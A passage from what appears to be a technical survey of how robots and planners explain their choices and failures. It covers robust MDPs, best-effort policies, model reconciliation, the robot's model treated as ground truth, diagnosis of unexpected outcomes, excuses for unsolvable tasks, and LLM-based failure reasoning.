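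max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P),

where V(π, P) is the value of π when the transition function is P. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the probabilities that hurt it most. If the set is finite, as with the two models of the courtyard, they call the problem a multi-environment MDP. In an interval MDP, each transition probability can lie anywhere between a lower and an upper bound. (Lally and colleagues used intervals of this kind to bound counterfactual probabilities.)

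For interval MDPs, the planner can solve the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible probabilities for action a in state s. The only change from the ordinary equation is the "min".

The planner finds the minimum by giving every outcome its lowest possible probability, then assigning the remaining probability from the worst outcome to the best, up to each outcome's limit. Suppose a lift ride takes 11 minutes with probability 0.05 to 0.2, three minutes with probability 0.1 to 0.4, and one minute with probability 0.5 to 0.8. The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. Raising the 11-minute ride to its limit of 0.2 uses 0.15 of this, and the other 0.2 raises the three-minute ride to 0.3. The lift then averages 3.6 minutes, so a robust planner prefers a ramp that always takes three minutes.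 The planner can also cite these probabilities to explain its choice, and an owner who knows that the lift jams far less than one time in five can object to them.

### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case separately for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the choice of model for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other, a property called rectangularity.

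Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a drone has to fly east and back in a steady wind, but the planner doesn't know whether the wind is from the east or the west. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 with the wind behind the drone and 0.6 against it, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in either wind. A planner that assumes rectangularity takes the worst wind for each leg separately, and gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If another drone succeeds with probability 0.5 in either wind, the planner will send that one. Its explanation, that the first drone might succeed only 36% of the time, is false under both of the models it started with.

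Researchers accept this distortion because the alternative is usually intractable. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that for general uncertainty sets, even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. He also shows that the equation is correct for every choice of rewards only if the set, with all blends of its members included, is rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proposes a compromise in which a few shared factors determine the probabilities across many states. Under an additional assumption, the problem can still be solved efficiently, and the worst cases are less extreme.

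S-rectangularity, a weaker form of rectangularity, lets one unknown affect several actions in the same state. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a single unknown probability helps one of two actions exactly as much as it hurts the other. If nature sets the probability after seeing the agent's action, it can hold the expected reward down to 55. If nature has to set the probability first, the agent can secure an expected reward of 75 by tossing a coin between the actions. Grand-Clément notes that random policies may be unsuitable in areas such as healthcare and asks, "how do you explain this to practitioners?"

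### Ties in the worst case

Suppose the robot has another route, D, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if the courtyard is paved and 0.6 if it isn't. B and D have the same worst case, so a robust planner may return either. If it returns B and the owner asks why the robot didn't take D, the only explanation the planner can give is that D is no better in the worst case. That is true, but D is better if the courtyard is paved and just as good if it isn't.

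*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to break such ties. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. D strictly dominates B, so B is not best-effort.

In one example, an agent tries to leave a state that earns nothing for one that earns a reward. One action succeeds with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and the other with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is 0, so the agent never leaves and every policy has value zero. Every policy is therefore optimal by the worst-case criterion, including one that always picks the worse action. Only the policy that always picks the better action is best-effort.

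Abate and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, at least one policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. Their algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Find all policies with the best worst case. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Otherwise, keep those that do best under the most favourable model. If only one is left, it is best-effort.
3. If several remain, prefer those whose value rises fastest as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and then, if necessary, those whose value falls slowest as they move away from the best case.

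The test used a grid where the agent can slip and stay where it is. Each direction has two actions, one with a known probability of slipping and a best-effort action whose probability might be lower but is never higher. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to return whichever action came first in the file. It picked the best-effort action in 85% to 90% of states when that action came first, but in only 21% to 23% when it came second, so the true explanation for a choice would often have been the order of the file. The new method picked the best-effort action in every state regardless of order, and its extra step less than doubled the running time.

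The refinement allows a new kind of contrastive explanation. If a policy is best-effort, then for any alternative that isn't equivalent to it, the planner can name a model in the set under which its own choice does better. The owner can check this without accepting the planner's probabilities. But that model may be far-fetched, and several policies often pass the test; for example, neither A nor B dominates the other.

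It also doesn't handle near-ties. If D succeeded with probability 0.599 on gravel instead of 0.6, B would have the better worst case by 0.1 percentage points, and the planner would choose B even though it is ten points less likely to succeed on a paved courtyard. Abate and colleagues leave policies that are almost optimal in the worst case to future work.

### Whether the worst case is a good reason

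Abate and colleagues point out that the wind doesn't choose its direction to thwart a drone, so planning as if it did may be too cautious. However, *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that a policy optimised for a single model can perform about as badly in the worst case as an arbitrary policy. Caution may also reduce performance only slightly, as in the corridor example of Li and colleagues, where always going right is optimal in one model and nearly optimal in the other.

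These results show that a robust choice can sometimes improve the worst case a lot while lowering average performance only a little, but they don't show that it will in a given case. In the courtyard example, choosing B lowers the average chance of success by 12 percentage points and raises the worst-case chance by 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure would be, so a robot that explains its choice by the worst case should state both figures.

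The planner can also leave implausible models out of the set. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the main difficulty as finding a set that is easy to compute with but not too conservative. Blesch and Eisenhauer build their set from the distributions that the data don't rule out at a given confidence level, then use the three criteria to choose the level.

A smaller set is more likely to omit the true model. Grand-Clément asks readers to prove that, if the planner builds the set from random data, the policy achieves its promised worst-case value at least as often as the set contains the true model. This guarantee covers errors from limited data, but not a variable missing from every model in the set. A planner may have to add new models when something happens that none of the existing ones allowed for.

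Even when the set of models includes the true one, the guarantee covers the chosen policy's value, not how it compares with other policies. If the courtyard turns out to be paved, route B works 70% of the time, as promised, but route A would have been better.

A robust policy may not be optimal under any of the models. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one model, the first action always leads to a point and the second to nothing, and under the other model it is the reverse. The policy with the best worst case chooses the first time by tossing a coin, sees what happens, and picks the right action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 4.29 points on average under either model, while an agent that knew the model would earn 4.74.

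One mathematical reply is Grand-Clément's result that a robust policy is optimal under some model in the uncertainty set if the set is s-rectangular and includes every blend of its members. In this example, however, that model is a half-and-half blend in which both actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal under it. Including the blends also allows the first result to be uninformative, which lowers the guarantee from 4.29 points to 2.37.

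A better reply is that a choice can be reasonable even if it isn't the best under any single hypothesis, like the safe drug that Jackson's doctor prescribes. The agent that starts with a coin toss can defend its choice in the same way, but if it calls the coin toss optimal, it should specify that it means optimal in the worst case.

### Generating the explanation

There seems to be little work on explaining robust policies. Research on robust planning is mostly about computing them, and most methods for explaining plans assume a single model.

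The procedure of Krarup and colleagues, which adds the user's alternative as a constraint and plans again, could in principle use a robust planner, but the worst cases of the two plans might then come from different models. Suppose route C uses a temporary walkway and succeeds with probability 0.5 if the courtyard is paved and 0.7 if it is gravel. C has a better worst case than A, so a planner might report to its owner that C works at least half the time while A might work only 40% of the time. Both statements are true, but the 0.5 comes from the model with a paved courtyard and the 0.4 from the model with gravel. An owner who took the difference of 0.1 as C's advantage would be wrong under both models, since A is ahead by 0.4 if the courtyard is paved and C is ahead by 0.3 if it is gravel.

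With two models, the robot can avoid this by giving both figures for each route. With thousands of uncertain probabilities, it could compare the two plans under two models, the one that is worst for its own choice and the one that most favours the user's alternative. When the robot compares B with A, these are the models in which the courtyard is gravel and paved, respectively, so it could say, "If the courtyard is still gravel, B works 60% of the time and A 40%. If it's paved, B works 70% of the time and A 90%. I chose B because A might work only 40% of the time."

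## Whose model counts as true in model reconciliation

An owner who questions a robot's plan usually has beliefs about the environment that often favour a different plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation that ignores these beliefs a "soliloquy". In the paper's alternative, model reconciliation, the robot looks for the differences between its model and the owner's that make the plan look wrong to the owner, and explains as few of them as possible.

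### The smallest change that makes the plan optimal

The method is for deterministic planning problems. A model M consists of an initial state, a goal, and a list of actions with their costs, preconditions and effects. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M (infinite if π doesn't reach the goal), and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan. A reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model Mᴿ, the listener's model Mᴴ, and a plan π that is optimal in Mᴿ.

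Chakraborti and colleagues break each model down into small statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An explanation is a set of edits to Mᴴ, each of which adds or deletes one statement. A complete explanation meets two conditions:

1. Every edit agrees with the robot's model. It adds only statements that Mᴿ contains and deletes only statements that Mᴿ lacks.
2. The plan is optimal in the listener's updated model M̂, so C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂).

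The minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest edits. The algorithm finds it by starting from Mᴴ and trying single edits, then larger combinations. It plans again in each resulting model and stops at the first one in which π is optimal.

Their example is Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot that topples if it drives without first tucking its arm and lowering its torso. To deliver a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. In its model, moving requires both a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A listener who knows none of these three facts will think tucking the arm is a wasted step. Telling the listener that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal in the listener's model.

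This explanation fails if the listener later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They will then think the robot needs a separate action to crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that stays complete whatever other differences between the models the listener learns about. In this example, it has two statements: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

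### Explaining an unnecessary step

These definitions refer only to the plan and the two models, not to the environment, so a robot with a false model can still give a complete and minimal explanation.

Suppose engineers have fitted Fetch with a wider base, so it can now drive safely with its arm out and its torso raised, but nobody has updated its model. The owner knows about the new base and correctly believes that Fetch can move without tucking its arm or lowering its torso. Their only error is not knowing that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The two models contain the same statements as before, so the explanations are the same.

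| Explanation | Statements | False statements | Errors in the owner's model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimally complete | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All differences | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The minimally complete explanation replaces the owner's true belief that the robot could skip the tuck with a false one, so the owner now accepts a plan with a wasted step. If the tucking mechanism breaks, the owner will conclude that the robot can't move at all.

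When the robot's and the listener's models disagree about whether a statement holds, exactly one of them is right, so changing the listener's model to match the robot's either removes an error or adds one. The explanation therefore reduces the number of errors only if the robot is right about more than half of the statements it changes. Action costs are an exception, because both models can have the wrong value.

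A robot can be accurate overall and still fail this test, because an explanation covers only points of disagreement. Suppose the robot is right about each statement with probability r and the owner with probability o, independently. When they disagree, the probability that the robot is right is

r(1 − o) / [r(1 − o) + (1 − r)o].

If the robot is right 95% of the time and the owner 80%, the robot is right in 83% of their disagreements. This falls to 50% if the owner is also right 95% of the time, and to 16% on matters where the owner is right 99% of the time.

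Chakraborti and colleagues could not have found this problem in their experiments. They created the listener's models by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's model, so the robot's model was correct wherever the two differed. They measured how long the explanations were and how long it took to find them. With ten differences, explanations needed two or three edits in block-stacking problems and one or two in rover problems. In a logistics domain with five differences, they needed four or five. The search slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

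In some settings, the robot probably knows more than the human. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a robot that searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside. Both start with the same blueprint, but only the robot sees which corridors are now full of rubble. The owner of a household robot, by contrast, may well know more about the kitchen than the robot does.

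### What "ground truth" refers to

Researchers differ on the status of the robot's model. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) list as the first assumption of model reconciliation that the agent's model is the ground truth. They find this reasonable because the explanation comes from the agent's perspective, and the agent "thinks" its model is correct. But this shows only that the explanation is sincere, not that the model is correct. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth", and that the robot can explain only with respect to what it believes. Yet they also describe the Fetch explanation as bringing the listener closer to the "robot's ground truth". When they discuss uncertainty, they use "ground truth" to mean what the human really believes.

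Mᴴ can stand for two things, which is part of the difficulty. Officially, it is the human's idea of the robot's model. On that reading, the explanation about the tuck is correct even after the engineers fit the wider base, because the robot's model still includes the requirement. The owner could learn that the model includes it and continue to believe, correctly, that the tuck is unnecessary.

In that case, however, the explanation would not achieve its purpose. Sreedharan and colleagues want both sides to agree that the plan is "the best decision that could have been made", and an owner who has spotted the robot's mistake will not agree. To persuade the owner, the explanation has to change what they believe about the environment, so it needs environment validity, which the two conditions don't provide.

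Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, give two reasons why a human might question a plan: the human is wrong about the robot's model, or the robot is wrong about the human's. If an explanation based on the first reason doesn't satisfy the human, they write, the robot can conclude that the second applies and find out more about the human. So if an owner replied that the wider base makes the tuck unnecessary, the robot would revise its picture of the owner. Later in the paper, they accept that the robot's beliefs can be wrong and that interaction could refine them, but the procedure for generating explanations has no step for refining them.

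The condition that every edit must agree with the robot's model prevents a planner from giving explanations that it knows to be false, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, discuss how model reconciliation techniques can be used to lie. The condition does not prevent honest errors, though, and would even stop the robot from agreeing with an owner whose model is right where the robot's is wrong.

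### Whether a robot would already have fixed its model

*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019), which studies the order in which a robot should present the statements in an explanation, responds to this worry in a footnote. The paper has the robot assume that its model is correct, and the footnote adds that if the robot knew its model was wrong, "it should have updated it in the first place!" The paper also notes that explaining may lead to an error report if someone finds that the robot's model is incorrect. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) repeats the point about error reports but omits the footnote.

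The footnote is right about a robot that knows which statement is false and what should replace it. If Fetch knew that its new base made the tuck unnecessary, it should delete the requirement and plan again, and there would be no tuck to explain. But Fetch doesn't know this, and misleading explanations come from errors the robot is unaware of.

A robot can also have good reason to think its model is wrong somewhere without knowing where. Suppose the model contains 200 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The robot should expect about two errors, but it has no reason to change any particular statement. Designers also leave some known errors in place because a simpler model is easier to plan with.

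The point about error reports is more promising. If a robot tucks its arm without comment, its owner has little basis for spotting an error. If it says that moving requires a tucked arm, an owner who knows about the new base can object. This only works if the owner has independent evidence and is willing to contradict the robot. The formal definition doesn't allow for objections, since it applies every edit to the listener's model. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the human might instead negotiate, for example to have the robot's model updated, but they leave this to later dialogue.

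Short explanations also make errors harder to find. If the planner's model and the listener's model differ in ten ways and the explanation mentions two, the listener can check only those two. Explanations include only differences, so the listener will not hear about any error that both models share.

### When the robot is unsure what the listener believes

The original method requires the robot to know the listener's model exactly, which is rarely realistic. Sreedharan and colleagues relax this with the incomplete models that planners use for doubts about the environment, except that the uncertain statements now concern the listener's beliefs. As with a plan, the robustness of an explanation E is the total probability of the models for which it works:

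R(E) = Σ Pr(Mᵢ), summed over the possible listener's models Mᵢ in which E makes the plan optimal.

An explanation with R(E) = 1 is called conformant.

Suppose Fetch estimates a 40% chance that the listener knows that moving requires a lowered torso, and an independent 50% chance that they know that tucking the arm lowers it. Telling them only that moving requires a tucked arm will fail if they know the first fact but not the second, because they will think the plan still needs a crouch to lower the torso. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the explanation's robustness is 0.8. Also telling them that tucking the arm lowers the torso raises the robustness to 1.

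These figures stay the same if the wider base has made the tuck unnecessary. In that case, the longer explanation leaves every possible listener believing something false. Its robustness is measured against uncertainty about the listener, not about the environment. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a robot might have to consider a distribution over models when the ground truth is unknown. The extension uses such a distribution only for the listener's model.

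*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* demonstrates the method with a search robot that is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs: whether each of two paths is open, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. That makes sixteen possible models. The conformant explanation has three statements, one of which the commander already knew. The robot can avoid this by asking questions first, such as whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the commander does, the robot may have nothing left to explain.

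The robot's question assumes that the path has collapsed. The robot takes a "no" to mean that the commander doesn't know this, and the method doesn't handle a commander who replies that the path is still open. If the robot instead asked "Has the path collapsed?", the answer could correct the robot's model.

Vasileiou and colleagues allow the listener to hold beliefs more or less firmly. Each belief has a weight, and the probability of a possible situation is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the beliefs that are true in it. The robot's model remains a fixed set of statements, which they again treat as the ground truth. An explanation has two parts: E⁺ contains statements from the robot's model for the listener to adopt, and E⁻ contains beliefs for the listener to give up. Its explanatory gain is

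G = log₂[P(φ | E⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂[P(E⁺ | not E⁻) / P(E⁺)],

where φ is the claim that the robot is explaining and P is the listener's probability. The first term measures how much E⁺ supports the claim. The second measures how much more believable E⁺ becomes when the listener gives up E⁻.

Their worked example uses abstract letters, but its structure fits the robot with the wider base. Let φ be the claim that the tuck is necessary. The robot's model includes the new base but still contains the statements that the robot topples with its arm out and that, if it topples, the tuck is necessary. The owner believes that the robot has the new base and that it doesn't topple with this base. Both beliefs are true, and each has a weight of 2. The owner has no belief about φ, which starts at 50%.

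If the owner accepts the robot's two statements about toppling, φ rises to 100%, which contributes 1 to the gain. At first, however, the owner gives those statements a probability of only about 10%. This rises to 50% if they give up the belief that the new base prevents toppling, which contributes another 2.4. The total gain is about 3.4. (Vasileiou and colleagues report 3.47 because they round 0.096 to 0.09.)

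If the owner holds both true beliefs more firmly, with a weight of 3, the robot's statements seem even less likely at first, and the gain rises to about 4.5. The false explanation therefore scores higher when the owner was more confident of the truth. Vasileiou and colleagues also define explanatory power, which adds credit for the probabilities of E⁺ and E⁻, but under their setting that credit is 0.5 in both cases.

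The same paper covers explanations that don't take the listener into account, where the weights can express uncertainty in the knowledge base that supplies the explanation. When two explanations support a claim equally well, the method ranks the more probable one higher, as in an example where the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.68. Vasileiou and colleagues don't carry this uncertainty about the speaker's knowledge over to reconciliation. They argue that a fixed approximation of the listener's model is likely to be inaccurate, but a robot's fixed model of its environment may be inaccurate too.

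### Letting the user correct the robot

In *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025), the user corrects the agent's model instead of the other way around. The logic represents what is true separately from what the agent believes, and it treats the user's knowledge as the truth. If a false belief keeps the agent from knowing that a plan would reach the goal, the explanation is the smallest correction that lets the agent know the plan works. The correction consists of a true statement to add and a false one to remove. In one example, the agent can make an object fragile by rapidly cooling it, but only if the object is metal. The agent wrongly believes that the object isn't metal until the user corrects it.

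The uncertainty here is about the agent's own model. Belle's agent can also gather evidence itself, for example by checking whether an object is made of glass before dropping it. He suggests adding outside knowledge only when no such check would be enough. These checks involve the environment directly, unlike the original definition and the extensions for uncertain listeners.

However, Belle assumes the agent is right about how actions work and can be wrong only about the initial facts. "Moving requires a tucked arm" describes how an action works, so his definition doesn't cover it. A modeller could get round this by writing the requirement as "a tucked arm or a wide base". Fetch's mistake would then be a false belief about its base, which the owner could correct. But the modeller would have to think of wide bases in advance.

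Belle's account also assumes that the user's model is correct, rather than the planner's. If an owner wrongly tells Fetch that it has the new base, the robot will drive off with its arm out and topple.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system in which a robot explains itself and the user can then correct it. The robot is a wheelchair with a mechanical arm, for people with severe motor impairments. It keeps a database of object types, a model of what it currently detects, and a list of actions with their preconditions. It doesn't need a full model of the user.

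When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model identifies the object and action in the question and searches these records for the obstacle. The robot may not have detected the green mug the user wants, for instance, or may have recorded the microwave as closed. The user can accept the explanation or contradict it.

If the user says the mug is there, the same model, which also processes images, searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the system relies on the user's statement and adds the mug to the robot's model, and the user steers the gripper towards the mug to show where it is. If the user says the microwave is open, the system overwrites the robot's belief without checking the camera. This is probably sensible, since someone looking at the door will rarely be wrong.

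On the real robot, the experimenters asked about two blocked tasks, grasping a cup and grasping a thermos, and corrected the robot's model. The robot then offered both tasks again and carried them out. Besch and colleagues also tested the system on 40 short simulated episodes, running each three times. One of the researchers and a language model separately judged whether each reply was correct, and the accuracy figures are averages of their verdicts.

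| What the system had to do | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that it had not detected an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition was not met | 11 | 78.8% |
| The same, with a glossary of unusual names | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

The glossary helped because the robot's records contained names such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. That test had only 33 runs, so the improvement amounts to four or five replies. A model given the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse on every test, as expected when the robot's beliefs cause the problem.

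These figures measure how often the system found the right obstacle or made a suitable suggestion, not how often users' corrections made the robot's model more accurate. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

In Besch and colleagues' system, users can correct only what the robot believes about the current scene, while general knowledge, such as new objects and skills, is left to experts. If Fetch used this system, its owner could tell it that its arm was tucked, but not that moving no longer required a tucked arm. An impatient owner might falsely say that the arm was tucked to get the robot moving, which would add another false statement to the robot's model.

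## Explaining outcomes the model did not predict

A robot can discover without an owner's help that its model is wrong when an action turns out differently from what the model predicted. If the model is stochastic, however, the unexpected outcome may be due to chance even though the model is correct. Revising the model after every failure will therefore soon make a good model worse, although a robot that attributes every failure to chance will never correct its model.

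### Bad luck or a wrong model

Suppose that in a robot's model, grasping a cup succeeds 90% of the time. The robot tries once and fails. The failure may be due to chance, or the cup may be stuck to the shelf, in which case a grasp succeeds only 10% of the time. Before the attempt, the robot assigned a 1% probability that the cup was stuck.

Imagine 1,000 such cups. Ten are stuck, and the first grasp fails on nine of them. The other 990 are loose, and the first grasp fails on 99. So 9 of the 108 failures involve a stuck cup, or about 8%. After n failures in a row, the probability that the cup is stuck is

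0.01 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ).

| Failed grasps in a row | Probability that the cup is stuck |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |

After one failure, the robot can honestly blame bad luck. After two, it should say that it doesn't know the cause yet. After three, it should tell its owner that the cup is probably stuck.

A different action may show sooner whether the cup is stuck. Suppose a nudge moves a loose cup 95% of the time and a stuck one 5% of the time. After one failed grasp, the probability that the cup is stuck is 8%. A failed nudge would then raise it to 63%, while a second failed grasp would raise it only to 45%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the robot repeats the same grasp from the same bad angle, the later failures add little evidence.

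An outcome can be very unlikely and still provide almost no evidence that the robot's model is wrong. Suppose a lift jams once in 1,000 rides according to the robot's model and once in 500 according to a rival model. Seeing a jam only doubles the odds of the rival model, from about 1% to 2%. The robot would need roughly 17,000 rides, on average, to gather as much evidence as three failed grasps provide about the cup.

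Bayes' rule also divides the probability only among the hypotheses the robot considers. Suppose a worn gripper would also cut the success rate to 10%, and has a prior probability of 2%. Once the robot includes this possibility, three failures leave a 64% chance that the gripper is worn, a 32% chance that the cup is stuck and a 4% chance of bad luck. The robot can therefore be confident that something is wrong while still being unsure whether the problem is the gripper or the cup.

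### One surprise in a deterministic model

A deterministic model allows only one outcome for each action in a given state, so a single unexpected observation shows that something is wrong. The error may be in the model of the action, the robot's estimate of the starting state, or the sensor reading.

In *DISCOVERHISTORY*, Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) look for the error in what the robot believes about the past. Their motivating example comes from May 2005, when the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed it was moving less than expected as it crossed a dune. The operators could not fully see its surroundings, but they assumed it was stuck in loose soil and planned its escape accordingly.

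The DiscoverHistory algorithm does something similar. It assumes that the robot knows how actions and events work but cannot observe every fact, such as where the sand pits are. Events happen automatically as soon as their conditions hold. Suppose a rover at location L0 tries to drive east. Its model predicts a move to L1, but the rover then observes that it is still at L0. The algorithm can repair such a contradiction in three ways:

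1. It can add an event that the robot did not observe.
2. It can remove an event that the robot merely assumed, provided that it also finds a condition of that event that did not hold.
3. It can change a hidden fact about the starting situation.

Adding a second move doesn't help here, because the rover is no longer trying to drive east after the first. So the algorithm removes the predicted move and looks for a condition that failed. One condition is that there is no pit at L0. Since the rover cannot observe pits, the algorithm assumes there was one at L0 all along, which makes the history consistent. It then adds any other events the pit would have triggered and checks that these don't contradict the observations.

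DiscoverHistory selects the explanations that need the fewest changes, and if several tie, the agent adopts the first one on the list. The selected explanation may not be the most probable, since the method favors one far-fetched fault over two everyday ones. The method also can't attribute an outcome to chance, because it assumes that all unpredictability comes from hidden facts. If a rover's wheels slipped at random one time in ten, the algorithm would have to assume a pit or some other hidden cause for each slip, and the rover might waste energy trying to dig itself out.

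Molineaux and colleagues compared an agent that used the algorithm with one that replanned after each surprise without explaining it. They ran both on 25 random problems in each of two simulated domains. Explaining surprises raised the share of goals achieved from 65.3% to 78.7% for rovers that faced hidden sand, pits and wind, and from 52.5% to 76.0% for satellites with hidden faults. The study did not measure how often the explanations were true. The agent's model already contained every kind of event that could go wrong, so the experiment also did not test what happens when the true cause is missing from the model.

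### When there is no plan to explain

Sometimes the planner finds no way to reach the goal, so the model predicts failure before the robot has done anything. The ShopWorld robot's answer, "it was impossible", gave its owner nothing to check. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) proposes a more informative answer. If someone orders a household robot to tidy the kitchen table and the kitchen door is locked, the robot can reply that it could do so if the door were unlocked.

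They define an excuse as a change to the starting situation, possibly including new objects, that would make the task possible. The change must not touch facts that contribute directly to the goal. Otherwise, supposing that the table was already tidy would count as an excuse. An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of it would make the task possible.

Some acceptable excuses are still shallow. In one example, a robot has to enter room 1, but rooms 1 and 2 are both locked and each contains the key to the other. The robot could say that it would succeed if room 1 were unlocked. But it could unlock room 1 itself if it had the key, so the missing key is a better excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse good if no other excuse explains it in this way, or if it belongs to a circle of excuses that explain one another. The lock on room 2 and the missing key to room 2 form such a circle.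 If room 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch the key to room 1 and use it to get the key to room 2. If it had the key to room 2, it could unlock room 2. A perfect excuse is the good excuse with the lowest weight, given a weight for each kind of change.

To find excuses, which are changes to the starting facts that would make a plan possible, the researchers add special actions to the planning problem that change facts directly. The planner can use these actions only at the start, and their high cost makes it use as few as possible. The researchers tested the method on standard problems from which they had deleted facts and objects until no plan existed. A fast search usually found an excuse within seconds, except in a storage domain, while a search for the lowest-cost excuse often exceeded its 30-minute limit. In one logistics problem, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5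 in about a second, and the lowest-cost search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. The researchers did not report how often an excuse named the deleted fact.

An excuse such as "I could have bought the glasses if they had cost $20 or less" would have drawn the owner's attention to the old price the shopping robot was using. But it doesn't show whether the obstacle is real or the model is wrong. When a robot says it could enter the kitchen if the door were unlocked, its owner has to check the door to know whether to unlock it or correct the robot.

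Göbelbecker and colleagues also leave out changes to how actions work, because there are too many to search. The Fetch robot's model, for example, wrongly requires it to tuck its arm before driving. If the tucking mechanism broke, their method could produce the excuse that the robot could move if its arm were tucked, but not that it could move if driving didn't require a tucked arm.

### Explaining a failed search, then checking the explanation

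*Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, by Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, describes a robot called Dora that explains its failures and then tests the explanations. Dora starts in an unfamiliar office building and has to find a magazine. It knows of no magazine or meeting room there, but it has general knowledge, for example that a meeting room contains a magazine with probability 0.8. Its planner therefore assumes that a meeting room lies beyond an unexplored spot (probability 0.3) and that the room contains a magazine, which gives the plan about a 24% chance of success.

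In their example, Dora finds a meeting room and searches it, then searches the office where it started, without finding the magazine. It then looks for extra assumptions that would have led it to expect exactly what it observed. It places these assumptions before the actions it has already carried out and replays those actions in its model. For this it uses a more detailed set of models, which include ways actions can fail and would make ordinary planning too slow. Dora concludes that the magazine is inside a container in the meeting room.

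Hanheide and colleagues require an explanation to give a definite value to every initially unknown fact on which the effects of the robot's actions depended, such as the magazine's position. Without this requirement, the easiest way to make Dora's failed search unsurprising would be to drop the assumption that the magazine was in the room. Dora would then have failed because it didn't know where the magazine was. They rule out such "explanation by omission" because, in their view, the true state of the world caused the failure, not the robot's lack of knowledge.

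This rule makes the explanation more useful, but it also forces Dora to give a specific explanation even when its evidence doesn't support one in particular. An explanation's probability is the product of its assumptions' probabilities, which measures how plausible the explanation was before the search. To find its probability after the search, Dora would have to compare it with every other explanation that fits, including bad luck. Suppose the camera misses a magazine in plain view three times in ten. After one failed search, the chance that the magazine is in plain view in the meeting room has fallen only from 80% to 55% (0.24 / 0.44), so searching again might be more sensible than assuming there is a container.

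To verify its explanation, Dora plans to find a person and ask four questions: whether there is a container in the room, whether there is a magazine in it, whether magazines are typically in containers, and whether containers are typically in meeting rooms. Positive answers to the first two questions update its map of the building, and positive answers to the last two update its general knowledge. Keeping these updates separate is important because one magazine in one container is poor evidence about magazines in general.

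In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) review work of this kind and argue that a robot should add an explanation to its knowledge once it has validated it by sharing it with people. How well this validates the explanation depends on whether those people know the answer. Someone who opens the container can settle Dora's second question, but finding the explanation plausible adds little to what Dora had already assumed.

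### Hypotheses from language models

All these methods choose among causes that somebody has written into the model, at least in general form. A language model can suggest causes that the programmers did not list.

*RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) uses a language model to work out why a robot cannot carry out an instruction, ideally before the robot tries. The model first links the words in the instruction to objects in the scene. It then generates questions about what could get in the way and calls tools to answer them, for example by measuring the distance to an object or checking whether something blocks it. Finally, it either reports a problem and explains it, or reports that there is no problem. If the instruction is to put a mug in a coffee machine, the model can check whether the machine already contains something, which a standard list of preconditions for "place"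 would omit.

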